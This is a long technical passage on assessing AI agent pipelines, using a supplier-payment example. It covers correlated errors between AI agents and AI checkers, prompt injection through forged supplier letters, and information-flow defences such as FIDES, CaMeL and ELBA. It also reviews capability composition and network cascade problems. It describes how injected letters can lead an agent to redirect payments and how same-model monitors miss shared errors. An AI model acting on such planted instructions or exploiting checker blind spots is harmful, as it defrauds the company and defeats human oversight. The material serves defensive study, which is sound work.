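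Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases. On a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The failures clustered in two of the 15 launch conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in all three languages.

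Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible trios. But one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48, and much of the gain probably comes from outvoting it. Voting did little about shared mistakes. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed on 429 inputs and a trio on 419.

### The 18,000-mission handoff experiment

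*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured joint failure in 18,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another. The missions were small retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. Fixed code scored every result, so an AI judge couldn't add correlated errors of its own. The work was part of a project on bounding the reliability of agent pipelines without assuming that agents fail independently.

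The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran either the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or one from Google (Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 missions for each. The last two columns follow from the published counts:

| Second agent | Both failed, where either failed | Second failed, where first failed | Second failed, where first succeeded |
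|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.4% |
| Different model, same vendor | 73.6% | 97.2% | 20.8% |
| Different model, different vendor | 79.4% | 87.3% | 6.0% |

When both agents used the same model, both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Using different models significantly weakened the association between their failures, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same in two other arrangements of agents. Choosing the second model from a different vendor did not consistently weaken the association further.

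The comparison relies mainly on the odds ratio, which doesn't change just because one agent fails more often overall. An assessor should care at least as much about how often the second agent fails when the first has failed, since this is the closest measure here to a conditional miss rate. Using Google's model as the second agent lowered that rate only from 92% to 87%. Switching to a weaker model can even raise it. The smaller Mistral model raised it to 97% because it failed more often whatever the first agent did.

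However, the agents formed a chain, in which a mission succeeded only if both met their own requirements. The second agent did not check the first. Correlated failures raise a chain's success rate because they are concentrated in fewer missions. The same-model pair succeeded on 59.7% of missions, whereas multiplying the two agents' success rates gives 38.1%. When the second agent is a checker, the same correlation makes harm more likely, because harm occurs exactly when both fail.

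It's also unclear how much of the 90% comes from shared blind spots and how much from cascading failure, since a bad result from the first agent gave the second one bad material to work with. In the two other arrangements, the agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output, so a handoff can't explain their joint failures. The same-model effect still appeared. One pair of workers, which ran Mistral Small throughout, failed together on 83–85% of the missions where either failed.

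Yet the shared model doesn't explain all the overlap in failures without a handoff either. The most weakly associated pair was two models from different vendors working separately, and the odds that one failed were still about 18 times as high when the other had failed. Some missions were presumably hard for any model. The experiment's limit of 160 tokens (roughly 120 words) per answer may also have been a common cause, since any agent that needed more room would fail.

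A smaller follow-up suggests that cascades matter a great deal. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, as the first agent, and it failed on 1.7% of 1,901 missions. Mistral Small, as the second agent, failed on 5.9%, compared with 37.2% when it received work from another copy of itself. The second agent seems to have mostly done well when it received good work and badly when it received bad work, which is undesirable in a checker.

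The design shows that shared blind spots exist without a handoff, but it doesn't show how much of the 90% comes from each mechanism, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also point out that the substituted models differed from Mistral Small in ability as well as identity. Separating the effects of ability and identity would take two different models with the same failure rate.

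### Does a different model family help?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared far more models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

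Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others' answers. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. A company that upgrades both its agent and its checker may therefore have fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them.

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much it helps to choose a checker from another model family (a group of related models, usually from one developer). They report the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models err on exactly the same items.

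*SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling e-commerce data, reports the largest gap, with 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The three most correlated pairs were all of models from different families, and the highest correlation was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities and found no detectable difference between pairs within a family and other pairs.

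These results are easier to reconcile than they look. *SynthAVE* used a panel of 21 configurations and compared the value of a new prompt with that of a new family, so some of its "within-family" pairs were probably one model with two prompts. Kohli's within-family figure rests on only two pairs, both of different models. The large gap may then be mostly between copies and non-copies, which is also what Bhardwaj and colleagues found. Similarly, Fortuna and Bertalanič report that errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

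Kohli expresses the cost of correlation as an effective number of votes. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 votes, and the 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth 2.6. However many judges one adds, the number can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, when independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. ("Wrong" means that they differed from the majority of 100 people, and some of the items are ambiguous.) Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

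Even a real drop in correlation may not be worth much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the two accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, then 2.9% of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one that has a correlation of 0.26 with the first lowers this share to 2.2%. If the replacement is less accurate and accepts 8% of false claims, the share is 2.9% again.

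Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. With that method, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another method, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models come from the same family.

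In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better predictor of shared failures than model family. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after adjusting for length and character frequencies. Models whose answers shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, but groups of five models chosen for low shared structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority votes than other groups of equal ability. The measure is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, but it can't replace a test on the company's own task.

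### What diversity buys, and how to measure it

Replacing a copy of the agent's model with a different model of equal or better quality usually helps somewhat. The evidence doesn't support treating the two models as independent afterwards, and it gives little reason to pay extra just to use a different vendor. A new model in the assistant would still read the forged letter, so giving the check different information, such as the register, should come before changing the model.

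To find out how much independence a particular pair has, the assessor has to run both parts on the same cases:

1. Collect real tasks for which the right account is known, and include hard ones such as good forgeries.
2. Run the agent on them and keep every harmful draft.
3. Put those drafts through the interface, mixed with ordinary ones, and count the share that gets through. This is the conditional miss rate.
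4. Compare it with the miss rate on planted errors. In the example that was 5%, and a much higher figure means that the check is weak where the agent is weak.
5. Repeat the check on the same harmful drafts, but replace the agent's summary with the original documents. Errors that the check now catches had been getting through because of the summary, so they were cascades.
6. Repeat it once more with the register. Errors that only the register reveals had a common cause in the documents.

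Repeats are easy to run with an AI checker. When people do the checking, different clerks should do each round, because a clerk who has already seen a case may remember it. The assessor also needs real clerks to find out whether their misses fall on the same drafts as the assistant's.

If the check misses 50 of the roughly 100 harmful drafts in 10,000 tasks, the 95% interval for the conditional miss rate runs from about 40% to 60%, which rules out 5%. Small improvements are much harder to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 92% to 87%, like the one with Google's model, the assessor would need about 600 harmful drafts, or about 60,000 tasks, from each version of the system.

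The assessor should also report results separately for each type of case. In the Eckhardt-Lee example, nearly all joint failures came from the hard 1% of cases. If criminals notice that forgeries work and send enough to make up 5% of tasks, the joint failure rate rises from 0.0081 to about 0.04, although neither component has changed.

Once the system is in use, the company often won't know which approved changes were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The company asks each model separately about two statements of which exactly one must be true, for example that the new account belongs to the supplier and that it does not. If both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one. The share of such pairs is a lower bound on their shared error, but it can be far below the true rate. Two models that consistently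 take a forged letter for a genuine one never contradict themselves, so this test would detect no shared error.

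## Tracing untrusted information to the supervised interface

Measuring how often two components fail together takes thousands of tasks. An assessor can find one kind of dependence much sooner by tracing which information reaches the clerk and who could have written it. This method, called information-flow control, comes from computer security. It labels each piece of data and updates the labels as programs copy, combine or summarise the data. An integrity label marks how far people can trust the data's sources. An integrity level, such as SIL 2, is a different concept that applies to a safety requirement.

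### How labels combine

The method was first used to protect secrets. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns every file and variable to a security class and specifies the classes to which information in each class may flow. For example, secret information may not reach a public file, even through other files. When a program computes a value from several inputs, the result belongs to the lowest class that all the inputs may flow into. Denning justifies this rule with a program that adds *a* and *b*. If the program could store the sum somewhere it couldn't store *a* alone, anyone could get around the ban on *a* by setting *b* to zero.

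Labels of this kind compose in a way that miss rates don't. In Denning's model, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure, so nobody has to analyse every possible sequence.

Information can also flow without being copied. Suppose *b* is not 0, and a program sets it to 0 if and only if *a* is 0. Anyone who sees *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was 0, even if the program didn't change *b*. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Likewise, if the payment agent marks a draft as urgent whenever a letter contains certain words, the mark carries information from the letter without repeating its text.

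K. J. Biba applied the idea to trustworthiness in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force. This reverses the direction of the restriction, which now keeps doubtful data from flowing up to programs that do important work instead of keeping secrets from flowing down to people without clearance. Under Biba's strict policy, a program can't read anything with a lower label than its own. A less strict version, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read anything, but the program's label drops to the lowest label it has read, and it can't then modify anything with a higher label. Biba proves for both policies that if information can travel from one file to another, through any number of programs, the last file's label is no higher than the first's.

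An output is therefore only as trustworthy as the least trusted input that could have influenced it:

$$\ell(\text{output}) = \min\{\ell(\text{input}) : \text{the input could have influenced the output}\}$$

The rule is deliberately cautious and applies even when nobody has shown that a doubtful input did any harm. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, a single untrusted input makes the output untrusted.

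### Labelling the payment system

The company can apply the rule manually by tracing one supplier's letter from the mailbox to the clerk. A model's context is all the input available to it when it produces its next output.

| Item | What could have influenced it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's letter | Anyone who can send mail to the company | Untrusted |
| Agent's instructions | The company | Trusted |
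| Agent's context, once it opens the letter | The instructions and the letter | Untrusted |
| Draft and summary | The agent's context | Untrusted |
| Assistant's context | The company's prompt, the draft and the summary | Untrusted |
| Text on the clerk's screen | The assistant's context | Untrusted |
| Register of supplier accounts | An employee's call to the number in the signed contract | Trusted |

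The assistant's context is untrusted because the assistant reads the draft, even if it comes from another developer and runs a different model. The agent's context also stays untrusted for the rest of the session, so one letter can affect the drafts for every supplier the agent handles afterwards.

It could do so through prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the letter as a single stream of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. A line in one supplier's letter might therefore get the agent to change another supplier's account. A forged letter can also just state a false account number, which an agent may copy into a draft even if it ignores every planted instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise notes that when defences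 separate instructions from data, attackers can still corrupt the values that an agent fills in.

A good test record doesn't change any of these labels. OpenAI's Dots resisted all 16,600 simulated attacks in their mail test, but a draft from Dots would be as untrusted as one from any other agent that had read the same letter. The test measured how often particular attacks succeeded, while the label depends on who could have influenced the draft. Biba's MITRE work treats these questions separately. Biba assumes that someone has already established that a program behaves properly, and his policies then protect the program from corruption.

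Biba also describes a ring policy, which lets a program read anything and keep its label, but the program must validate what it reads and someone must verify that it does. A company that trusts an agent's drafts because the agent passed its tests is in effect using the ring policy without the verification.

Test records are also a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites research in which attackers defeated a combination of two well-known defences every time, and 12 other defences with similar ease.

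A draft can be untrusted and still be correct. All the drafts in the example are untrusted, but only 1 task in 100 produces a harmful one.

### When an approval counts as an endorsement

Endorsement is a deliberate step that raises the integrity label of data after a check. Without it, the company could never act on a supplier's change of bank. A click on the approve button counts as an endorsement only if it follows such a check, even when the clerk is a trusted employee.

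However, a clerk who sees only the agent's summary isn't endorsing anything, because under the combining rule the decision is as untrusted as the letter the agent summarized. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that information can influence a decision without justifying it. The summary influences the clerk's decision but gives no independent reason to think the account belongs to the supplier.

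The approval counts as an endorsement if the clerk checks the fact itself against a trusted source, for example by comparing the account number with the register. Asking the assistant whether the number matches the register isn't enough, because the assistant's answer comes from an untrusted context. The clerk has to see the register entry directly, or ordinary software has to make the comparison.

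An endorsement should also cover only what the clerk checked. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, builds this limit into software. Once trusted code has validated a value from an untrusted source, the agent can use the value in one named field of an action. For example, the agent can put a file path from an error log in the path field, but can't use it to choose the tool or mark the change as approved. The word "approved", copied from a message, has no authority, and copied text counts as untrusted again when another agent reads it. By the same logic, the clerk's check of an account number wouldn't cover a request in the same letter to pay early.

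Kolluri and colleagues use broader endorsements to save the user's time. In their example, an email lists ten tasks, each of which would normally need approval. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten after asking once. That works well if the email is harmless, but the endorsement also covers any task an attacker has added. For supplier letters, endorsing one account number at a time would be safer.

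Kolluri and colleagues' experiments include no real users. They assume that a person approves harmless actions and stops those that result from an attack, a strong assumption for a clerk reading text that an attacker may have influenced. They acknowledge that attackers might manipulate what an approval prompt displays, and they suggest showing people the data's labels and origins, which attackers can't alter. The clerk's screen could mark the account number as "from the supplier's letter, not confirmed". Ordinary software would have to add that mark, because an assistant that had read the letter might leave it out.

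### Systems that enforce labels on agents

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps untrusted text away from an agent's planner. The planner uses a language model to choose each action. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

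When the planner needs information from a variable, it can query a second, quarantined model, which can read the variable but can't use tools. FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves no room for planted instructions. The planner can also read the variable directly, but its context then becomes untrusted. Before each consequential action, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the action if they violate the policy.

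Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks that includes prompt-injection attacks. An ordinary agent using the model GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. FIDES without the final policy check fell for 21, since nothing stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables and carrying on. With the check, no attack succeeded against either agent. (These counts leave out cases that the benchmark misjudged.)

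The result of zero depends on the fields being labeled correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. A company has to work out for itself which fields an outsider could write to.

The check also blocks a lot of legitimate work. The percentages below are for tasks completed when there was no attack:

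| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no check | Ordinary agent with check | FIDES with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding the data recovers much of the loss in most categories, but FIDES still completes only about half of the banking tasks. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to block. Some of the other failures came from GPT-4o, which often confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the travel score rose from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose less.

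Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are uneven. The protected agents have to finish without any human approval, while the unprotected agent is scored as if a person could step in any number of times. In their AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without help. FIDES completed 50.1%, and their own design, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Prudentia builds on FIDES by giving the planner information about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. Labels can therefore save work for a company that would otherwise have a person approve every consequential action.

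FIDES's formal guarantee covers only explicit flows, so untrusted data might still affect which tools the agent calls and in what order. Ruling this out would require noninterference, the property that changing untrusted inputs cannot change what a protected part of the system does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves such a property for agents written in a special language, but Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for practical use.

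The policies in the FIDES tests leave a more serious gap for the payment system because they don't check the values the agent fills in. Suppose the company tells the agent to copy the account number from each letter into the supplier file. The planner would choose this action based on trusted instructions, without opening the letter, and the forged number would go straight into the file. A stricter policy could require the account number to be trusted. That would block the forged number, but it would also block every genuine change of bank until someone endorses the new number.

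CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates control flow (which steps run) from data flow (which values move between them). A model writes the whole plan as a program before it sees any outside data, and an interpreter then runs the program and checks where the values go. A letter can't add a step to the program, but it can still supply a false account number, so CaMeL relies on its data-flow policies to stop that. Because the plan is fixed, the agent can't change course in response to what it finds. Kolluri and colleagues report that deterministic defences such as CaMeL and FIDES complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo.

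*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system that lets an agent alternate between reading data and acting. The agent writes small programs, and before each one runs, a type checker rejects it if it could break the rules. Each computation carries a label that drops when it reads untrusted data, much as in Biba's low-water-mark policy. A later action fails if it needs a higher label. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies switched on.

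The attack test is more informative than most because it assumes that the attack has already fooled the model. Four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's Slack attacks even without policies, so the standard benchmark couldn't show whether the policies worked. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed a subagent's real task whenever it received the attacker's text, leaving only the data containing the attacker's instructions. Between 114 and 310 of 735 attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. The policies also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

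An assessor could test the payment system in the same way, by replacing the agent with a program that always drafts a payment to a thief's account. If the money still can't reach that account, the assessor no longer needs to know how well the agent resists attacks.

Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, tracks where the text in each field of an action came from and what influenced the agent to choose it. If a tool's name comes from a trusted list but a planted message made the agent pick it, CXI treats the choice as untrusted. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, CXI allowed no unauthorised actions that the test could detect, and 231 episodes (58%) ended with the task safely completed. CXI does not guarantee that an authorised action is a good one.

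FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia assume that the planner's model is trustworthy and that attacks come in through the data. They therefore address planted instructions but not the other three reasons for dangerous behaviour in Anthropic's list: overstepping, honest mistakes and a goal of the agent's own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead treats the model as untrusted and has software outside the model check every action. That seems the better assumption for the payment agent, which sometimes misreads genuine letters. It also simplifies the labelling, because everything the agent writes is then untrusted, whatever it has read.

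Labels are also easy to lose at the handoff, because the payment agent's drafts sit in a database until the clerk arrives in the morning. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores a confidential forecast and puts it into a report three days later. FIDES doesn't detect the link because its labels are lost when the first session ends. The company can avoid this by storing the label with each draft and having the interface treat any unlabeled draft as untrusted.

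Cai and colleagues' own tool, NeuroTaint, stores this history and examines an agent's logs afterwards. It looks for reworded content and replaces a suspect source with neutral text to see whether the agent would still have acted the same way. On their benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block actions in advance, not to establish afterwards which source caused them. NeuroTaint is useful for investigating an incident, but because it misses 6.5% of flows, it can't replace a check before the payment.

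### When everything becomes untrusted

The main difficulty with labels is that they spread, and once everything has the same label, the labels can't be used to decide what to allow. Biba noticed this in 1977. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program can lose access to files it needs just by reading something with a lower label, and the only remedy is to restart it. In a variant where the labels of files drop too, careless use eventually gives every program and file the lowest label in the system. Language models make the problem worse because they mix all their inputs. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, developers can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of everything in its context.

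Finer labels are the most practical remedy. FIDES labels each field of an email separately, so a timestamp can stay trusted even when the message body is untrusted. But the agent may then decide with less information. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's untrusted description, and the agent judged the transaction suspicious from the amount alone. It changed the password without violating any policy, although the description might have shown that the transaction was innocent.

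The payment company could also restart the agent for each letter, so that one supplier's letter can't affect another supplier's draft. But then the agent couldn't notice that two suppliers had apparently moved to the same new account, which is an obvious sign of fraud.

Other proposals try to measure influence. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes work by Siddiqui and colleagues on this problem, which the paper calls label creep. Their method finds the parts of the context that influenced an answer and has the model answer again using only those parts, so the new answer needs only their labels. This helps when the untrusted text was irrelevant, but an account number copied from a letter will always depend on the letter.

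Quantitative labels record how much information could have passed from an untrusted source. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and FIDES can allow an action if the untrusted source influences it only through such an answer. This makes it hard to insert instructions, but it doesn't limit the harm the answer can do. If the planner uses the quarantined model to check whether a letter is genuine, a wrong "yes" is enough for a forged letter to succeed. An eight-digit account number carries less than 27 bits, yet it can redirect every payment meant for a supplier.

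A company might instead raise the label of mail from authenticated sources, such as messages with a valid digital signature. This would stop a stranger from impersonating a supplier, but it wouldn't stop a thief who had taken over the supplier's real mailbox or a dishonest employee of the supplier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that authentication establishes where something came from, not whether it is correct.

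The new account number remains untrusted under all of these remedies, as it should, because the letter determines it. With the fixed rule and the register in place, the company can leave the whole draft untrusted. A forger who can't tamper with the rule or the register could still delay a payment but couldn't redirect it.

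## Looking for hazards that only the connected system has

The case for the register assumes that nothing in the finished system lets a forger reach the register or get around the rule. Testing the parts separately can't establish this, because some hazards arise only when the parts are connected, even if each works as its developers intended. For example, connecting an agent to payment software may create a hazard even if the agent was harmless without access to money and the software was harmless when only employees used it.

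### Abilities that combine

Suppose the company's background agent can read mail from anyone but can't change the supplier file. The supervised interface can change the supplier file, but its developer approved it for drafts that employees type in. An outsider can't redirect a payment through either one alone, but once the company connects them, mail from an outsider can lead to a change in the file.

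Spera (2026) proves the general point in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The model consists of a list of capabilities and a list of rules, where each rule specifies which capabilities together produce another one. The closure of a set of capabilities $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is found by starting with $A$ and repeatedly adding the result of every rule whose requirements are all present, until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

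The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. In the payment system, let $u_1$ be taking in text from outsiders, $u_2$ changing the supplier file, and $f$ an outsider's control over where payments go, which is forbidden. The rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

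Each part is safe, and the two together are not.

The result depends on a rule with two requirements. If every rule had only one, each hazardous capability of the connected system would follow from a single starting capability in one of the two parts, and that part would have been unsafe by itself. A diagram whose arrows each run from one box to another therefore can't show this hazard unless someone adds a box for the combination.

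Spera largely accepts the objection that this is elementary and has long been known, writing that the failure "is not a new mathematical observation", that it already appears in the logic programming of the 1970s, and that security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. Accountants use the same idea when they have one employee approve invoices and another send the money. Spera claims that the application to AI agents is new, along with methods for checking them.

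The simplest of these methods is also the most useful: the assessor checks a particular system by computing one closure, and the work grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. Some of the paper's other theorems look wrong. One is that it is computationally hard (coNP-complete) to decide whether a combination is a minimal unsafe one, meaning that removing any member makes it safe. But an assessor can decide this quickly by computing the closure of the whole combination and then the closure with each member left out. Another is that added capabilities bring diminishing returns, but in the three-capability example $u_2$ adds one capability by itself and two when $u_1$ is already there. Neither problem affects the main result.

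Spera also writes that better component design can't repair the failure. That is true if each developer checks only whether its own part can reach $f$. A company that knows the joint rule can remove $f$ from the closure by adding a requirement that neither part can meet. For example, if payments must match the register, redirecting one takes $u_1$, $u_2$ and the ability to write to the register. Adding a clerk who misses 5% of wrong accounts doesn't remove $f$, because the model has no probabilities and the outsider can still succeed.

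Spera examined 900 trajectories (sequences of steps in which an agent uses several tools) from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them, with a 95% interval of 39.4% to 45.8%. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

Most joint dependencies are presumably harmless. In Spera's example of a travel agent, finding the best price requires the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. The 42.6% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often connected agents are unsafe, and Spera doesn't present it that way. But it suggests that an assessor who draws only one-to-one arrows will misrepresent many real systems. This conclusion is provisional because an automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, people checked only a tenth of the sample, and results from two further benchmarks are still pending.

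In practice, the main difficulty is writing the rules. If nobody thinks of a dangerous combination, the rules will omit it and the computation will show the system as safe.

### Exposures that add up

Designers of military networks faced a related problem in the 1980s. The US National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987), guidance on networks that handle classified information, calls it the cascading problem.

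In its example, System A holds Secret and Top Secret information, and all its users have at least Secret clearance. System B holds Confidential and Secret information, and all its users have at least Confidential clearance. Officials have judged each system strong enough to keep two neighbouring levels apart. A link between them carries Secret files. An attacker could then proceed as follows:

1. Defeat the protection in System A and relabel a Top Secret file as Secret.
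2. Send the file to System B, which the link allows because both systems handle Secret files.
3. Defeat the protection in System B and relabel the file as Confidential.

A person with only Confidential clearance can now read a Top Secret file. The network covers three levels, but neither system is approved to protect all three. Each system followed the rule for connections, which lets it send a file only to a neighbour approved for that file's label or a higher one, so the problem is visible only when someone looks at the whole network.

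The guidance includes a quick test called the nesting condition. A pair of systems passes if their ranges of levels do not overlap or if one range contains the other. If every pair passes, no cascade is possible. Systems A and B fail because both ranges include Secret and neither contains the other. The test is cautious, since A and B would fail even without a link between them.

The cascade condition is a more exact test. It requires every path along which information could leak to include at least one system strong enough for the path's whole span. Two moderately strong systems don't meet this requirement, even though the attacker has to defeat both.

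*Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* (Abrams, Child and colleagues, 1990) reports an argument by T. M. P. Lee that two systems in security class B2 can together resist an attacker about as well as one system in the stricter class B3, or better. The argument requires the two systems' flaws to be statistically independent. Lee warned that this is hard to demonstrate, since both systems may use the same protection software or follow the same flawed design. The same doubt applies to an AI agent and an AI assistant built on one model.

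#### A cascade of trust

The cascade carries over to agents if levels of trust replace levels of secrecy. In the payment system there might be three:

| Trust level | What it covers | Which part handles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text from outsiders | Agent |
| 2 | Internal drafts | Agent and interface |
| 3 | Instructions to pay | Interface |

The agent's developer approved it for turning outside text into internal drafts, and considered light checks enough because a draft can't move money. The interface's developer approved it for turning internal drafts into payment instructions, and assumed that employees would write the drafts. The two ranges overlap at level 2 but neither contains the other, so the pair fails the quick test. Once the company connects the two components, an outsider's text can become a payment instruction, and neither developer approved a component for that full range.

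The agent version is worse than the military one in one respect. A spy has to break into two systems to lower a file's label twice, but each part of the payment system normally raises information from one level to the next, so a forged letter may only need to be convincing. The integrity labels described earlier prevent this if they are passed along with the draft, which then stays at level 1 until somebody endorses it.

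The military remedies are to put a stronger system somewhere on the path or to remove a link. End-to-end encryption can also help when the systems in the middle don't need to read the data, but it wouldn't help here because the interface has to read the draft. The company therefore needs at least one check that is strong enough for the whole path from outside text to payment, and the fixed rule with its register could be that check. In larger networks, it may be unclear which links to change. *The Cascade Vulnerability problem*, by Gritzalis and Spinellis, applies simulated annealing, a search method based on random changes, to correct such networks.

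A connection can also spread a risk that only one group has accepted. The National Computer Security Center calls this the propagation of local risk. A software team might run its agent with most permission checks off and accept the consequences for its own files. If the accounts department then connects that agent to the payment interface, the department takes on a risk it never agreed to. The center suggests measures such as one-way connections and manual review of what crosses the link.

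The same guidance gives a reason to doubt that such a network should have a single rating. In its example, two systems in the top class, A1, are linked with two in B2. The whole network could rate no higher than B2, and that rating could mislead people about the protection in the two A1 systems and the links between them.

### How the Common Criteria handle connected products

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, provide a separate procedure for products built from certified parts. Certification of each part gives no formal assurance about how the parts interact, or about weaknesses that the connection introduces. Evaluators therefore examine the combination and grade it with one of three composed assurance packages (CAPs):

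| Package | Design information about the combined product | Attackers it must resist |
|---|---|---|
| CAP-A | A description of the interfaces | No stated level |
| CAP-B | Also the design of the subsystems | Basic |
| CAP-C | Also the design of the modules | Enhanced-Basic |

For all three packages, evaluators test the interfaces and look for weaknesses in the combined product. The scale stops at Enhanced-Basic because evaluators receive too little design information about the combination to search more thoroughly. A product made from two highly certified parts can therefore have much lower assurance than either part.

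This limit matters for safety-critical equipment. In *Trustworthy MILS*, Schwarz, Müller and Söding-Freiherr von Blomberg (2015) studied the packages for use in aircraft and compared CAP-C to EAL4, the fourth of seven assurance levels for single products. They thought EAL5 was a better match for the most critical aircraft systems. The evaluation work can also grow quickly because evaluators assess each pair of a supporting part and a part that relies on it, so five of each would make 25 pairs.

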